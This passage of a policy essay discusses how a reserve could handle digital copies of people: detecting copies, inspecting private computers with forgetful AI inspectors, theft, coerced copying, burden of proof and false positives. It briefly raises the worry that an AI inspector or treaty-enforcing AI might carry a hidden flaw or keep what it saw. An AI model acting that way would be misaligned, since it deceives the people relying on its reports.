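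If nobody recorded a copy, an official could compare its structure with a stored scan. A close match across billions of connections would be very hard to explain by chance, though years of learning or deliberate editing would make the match weaker. Without a stored scan, the official might ask Ana and the emulation separately about an afternoon that neither had written about. That works only if both answer honestly, and Ana has little reason to do so if she would lose 10 units a year because of a match. Even a perfect match would show only where the mind came from, so the official would still need other evidence of who decided to run it.

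### Inspecting private computers

Finding unrecorded copies would require access to private computers. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to monitor these, because somebody could create, imprison or murder digital minds on them without anyone outside noticing. To protect privacy, they suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the computer, report whether crimes were taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public, so everyone could check how it worked.

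This kind of inspection would be less intrusive than a human search. A police officer who searches Ana's computer for an emulation can't forget any medical records they see, whereas the inspector might leave behind only a "yes" or "no". But the protection depends on how many questions the government can ask. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one person among a million, so repeated inspections could reveal a great deal. The law should specify the question in advance, such as whether the machine is running an unregistered copy.

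Published code does not prove that the inspector on Ana's computer is running that code, or that it has forgotten what it saw. Bostrom and Shulman raise a similar worry about treaties enforced by AI, where one party might hide a flaw in the AI that the other can't detect. They also think an AI could violate someone's privacy just by working out their inner thoughts from their public behaviour. An inspector that read a copy's memories would intrude further, and it would intrude on Ana as well as the copy, since they share the memories from before the scan. Some owners might also escape inspection altogether, because cryptography may make some things easier to hide.

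Rescuing a mind from torture could justify a search, but taking Ana's 10 units to give each neighbour an extra 0.10 hardly could. If the same inspectors did both, people would hide copies from the officials meant to protect those copies. Inspections would be easier to defend if they led only to help for the copy and a bill for its bond, and if officials needed specific evidence before searching a home.

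### Stolen copies

Suppose a thief takes Ana's scan from the clinic and runs 50 copies. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest banning simulations of living people without their consent. Such a ban would make the thief an offender and Ana a victim. Lawmakers would have to define "simulation", since a chatbot that parodies a politician also simulates a living person. For the reserve, the ban need only cover simulations of whole minds.

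A rule based only on whether copies exist would penalise Ana for the theft. Forfeiture would take all 10 units of her income, and an equal split among 51 people would leave her with 0.2, a tenth of what she needs to live. The rule should therefore apply only to copies that the original chose to make. The thief should owe the 250 units in bonds, and public money should support the copies if the thief can't pay. A court could order the thief to return the scan, but it could not give the copies to Ana or delete them, because they are victims too.

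Some people would report thefts that never happened. Ana, for example, could leave the file where a friend would find it, and the two could share the profits. Investigators could check who paid for the computers and who received the profits. If Ana had only been careless with the file, a fine would be more appropriate than the loss of her livelihood.

### Copies made under pressure

Employers may want copies of their best workers, and a worker who fears being fired may agree to be scanned. Bostrom and Shulman list employers among the sources of social pressure that could lead people to accept harmful changes to their minds, and suggest stronger standards for informed consent.

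A court and a regulator have already ruled on a milder form of pressure. World used to offer people its own cryptocurrency for having their irises scanned. Torpey reports that in May 2025 Kenya's High Court found that World had used this inducement to obtain people's consent, and ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected there. In October 2025 the Philippines' privacy commission called the tokens "undue influence" that made consent invalid. World now offers to put its iris scanners, called Orbs, in employers' offices, where staff may find it harder to refuse a scan.

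If offering a few tokens can invalidate consent to an iris scan, threatening someone's job should invalidate consent to being copied. But banning every inducement would go too far, because it would stop a surgeon from selling a copy's services for a fortune. A better test is what would have happened if the worker had refused. If Ana would have kept her job on the same terms, the offer was probably fair.

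The Kenyan remedy would not work for a copy that is already running. A court can order an employer to delete an unused scan, but deleting a conscious copy would kill someone who did nothing wrong. It would be better if Ana kept her share, the employer paid the bond and a penalty, and the copy were free to leave. Under forfeiture, a worker who gave in to pressure to be copied could later lose her job and have no reserved share to live on.

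### Copying abroad

Ana could send her scan to a country that has no rule on copying and run 900 copies there. Under the keep rule, this takes nothing from her neighbours, but it puts the copies at risk. They would have no bond to support them and might live under a law that treats them as property. Under forfeiture, sending the scan abroad would also let Ana keep her 10 units a year, as long as nobody at home found out.

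A country can regulate what its people do elsewhere, as the United States does when it taxes its citizens' foreign income. The reserve could require claimants to declare their copies anywhere in the world and pay the usual bonds. Enforcement would depend on other governments sharing their records. Bostrom and Shulman warn that organisations of selfless minds with a common goal could spread across several countries and withstand action by any one country. A large copy family might do the same if its members were that devoted to one another.

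A country acting alone can still control its own computers, so it could demand a bond before anyone ran a foreign copy on them. This would also stop people from making copies abroad and immediately bringing them home. Someone who moved to the country after lawfully making copies elsewhere would be in much the same position as Omar, who copied himself before the rule began, and should not lose a share for it.

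### A copy that denies its origin

A copy might deny that it came from Ana because it wants a life of its own, because she has told it to, or because somebody has deleted its memories of where it came from. Its motives depend partly on the rule. Under forfeiture, a copy that cares about Ana can save her income by lying. Under an equal split with one copy, a successful denial raises her share from 5 units to 10, and the two could secretly divide the gain.

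A digital mind with no connection to Ana could also threaten to claim that she made it unless she paid. If she would lose 10 units a year from a finding against her, she might pay up to that amount to prevent the false claim. Under the keep rule, she would have reason to pay little more than the price of a bond.

Officials should not settle a dispute over copying on a claim or denial alone. A comparison with a stored scan would be better evidence. An inspector could make the comparison and report only whether the two matched. If the copy supports itself and asks for nothing, officials may have no good reason to insist on this check. Ana would still owe the bond if other records showed that she had made the copy, but the copy need not have further contact with her.

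### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It should fall on whoever can most easily produce the evidence, and it should be heavier when a mistake would do more harm.

| Disputed fact | Who should prove it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant is alive and has enrolled only once | The claimant | One visit is enough |
| The claimant has made a copy | The administrator | Nobody can prove that no copy exists anywhere |
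| The original agreed to the copy | Whoever ran it | They could have recorded the consent first |
| A theft or threat was staged | The administrator | Real victims may have no records |

To prove that she had never copied herself, Ana would have to search every computer in the world, so her accusers should have to bring evidence, especially if they would profit from her forfeiture. Many courts decide ordinary civil cases on whether a claim is more likely true than not, but require much stronger proof for a criminal conviction. Taking away someone's income for life resembles a criminal penalty, so it should require the stronger proof. The civil standard seems adequate for a refundable bond of 5 units.

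### False positives

Suppose a reserve has 100,000 claimants, 100 of whom have copied themselves. A test for copying flags 99% of people who have copied themselves and wrongly flags 1% of those who have not. It would flag 99 of the 100 copiers, but also 999 of the other 99,900 claimants. Only about 9% of the 1,098 people flagged would have copied themselves, so a positive result alone would fall far short of even the civil standard of proof.

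A second test with the same accuracy would raise the figure to about 91%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If both tests misread the same harmless medical scan, the second would add little. Officials could instead test only people they already had evidence against. If one in ten of these people had copied themselves, about 92% of those flagged would be copiers.

If the reserve acted on the first test alone, forfeiture would take 9,990 units a year from innocent people and 990 from copiers. An innocent 40-year-old would lose the equivalent of the whole 274-unit payout. Under a plain keep rule, nobody would lose anything because of a false result. With a bond, an innocent person would pay 5 units once, less than 2% of the loss under forfeiture, and could get them back with interest.

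A bond also makes mistakes easier to notice, because the money is meant for a particular copy. If nobody can find that copy, officials have a reason to review the case. Under forfeiture, the money goes to the other claimants, who have no reason to question the result.

The test also misses one of the 100 copiers. Under forfeiture, this costs each of the other claimants about 0.0001 units a year. Under the keep rule with a bond, the missed copy bears the loss, as it has no fund to pay for its electricity if it can't find work. Copies should therefore be able to report themselves and ask for support. They could do so more freely if reporting cost their original 5 units instead of a lifetime's income.
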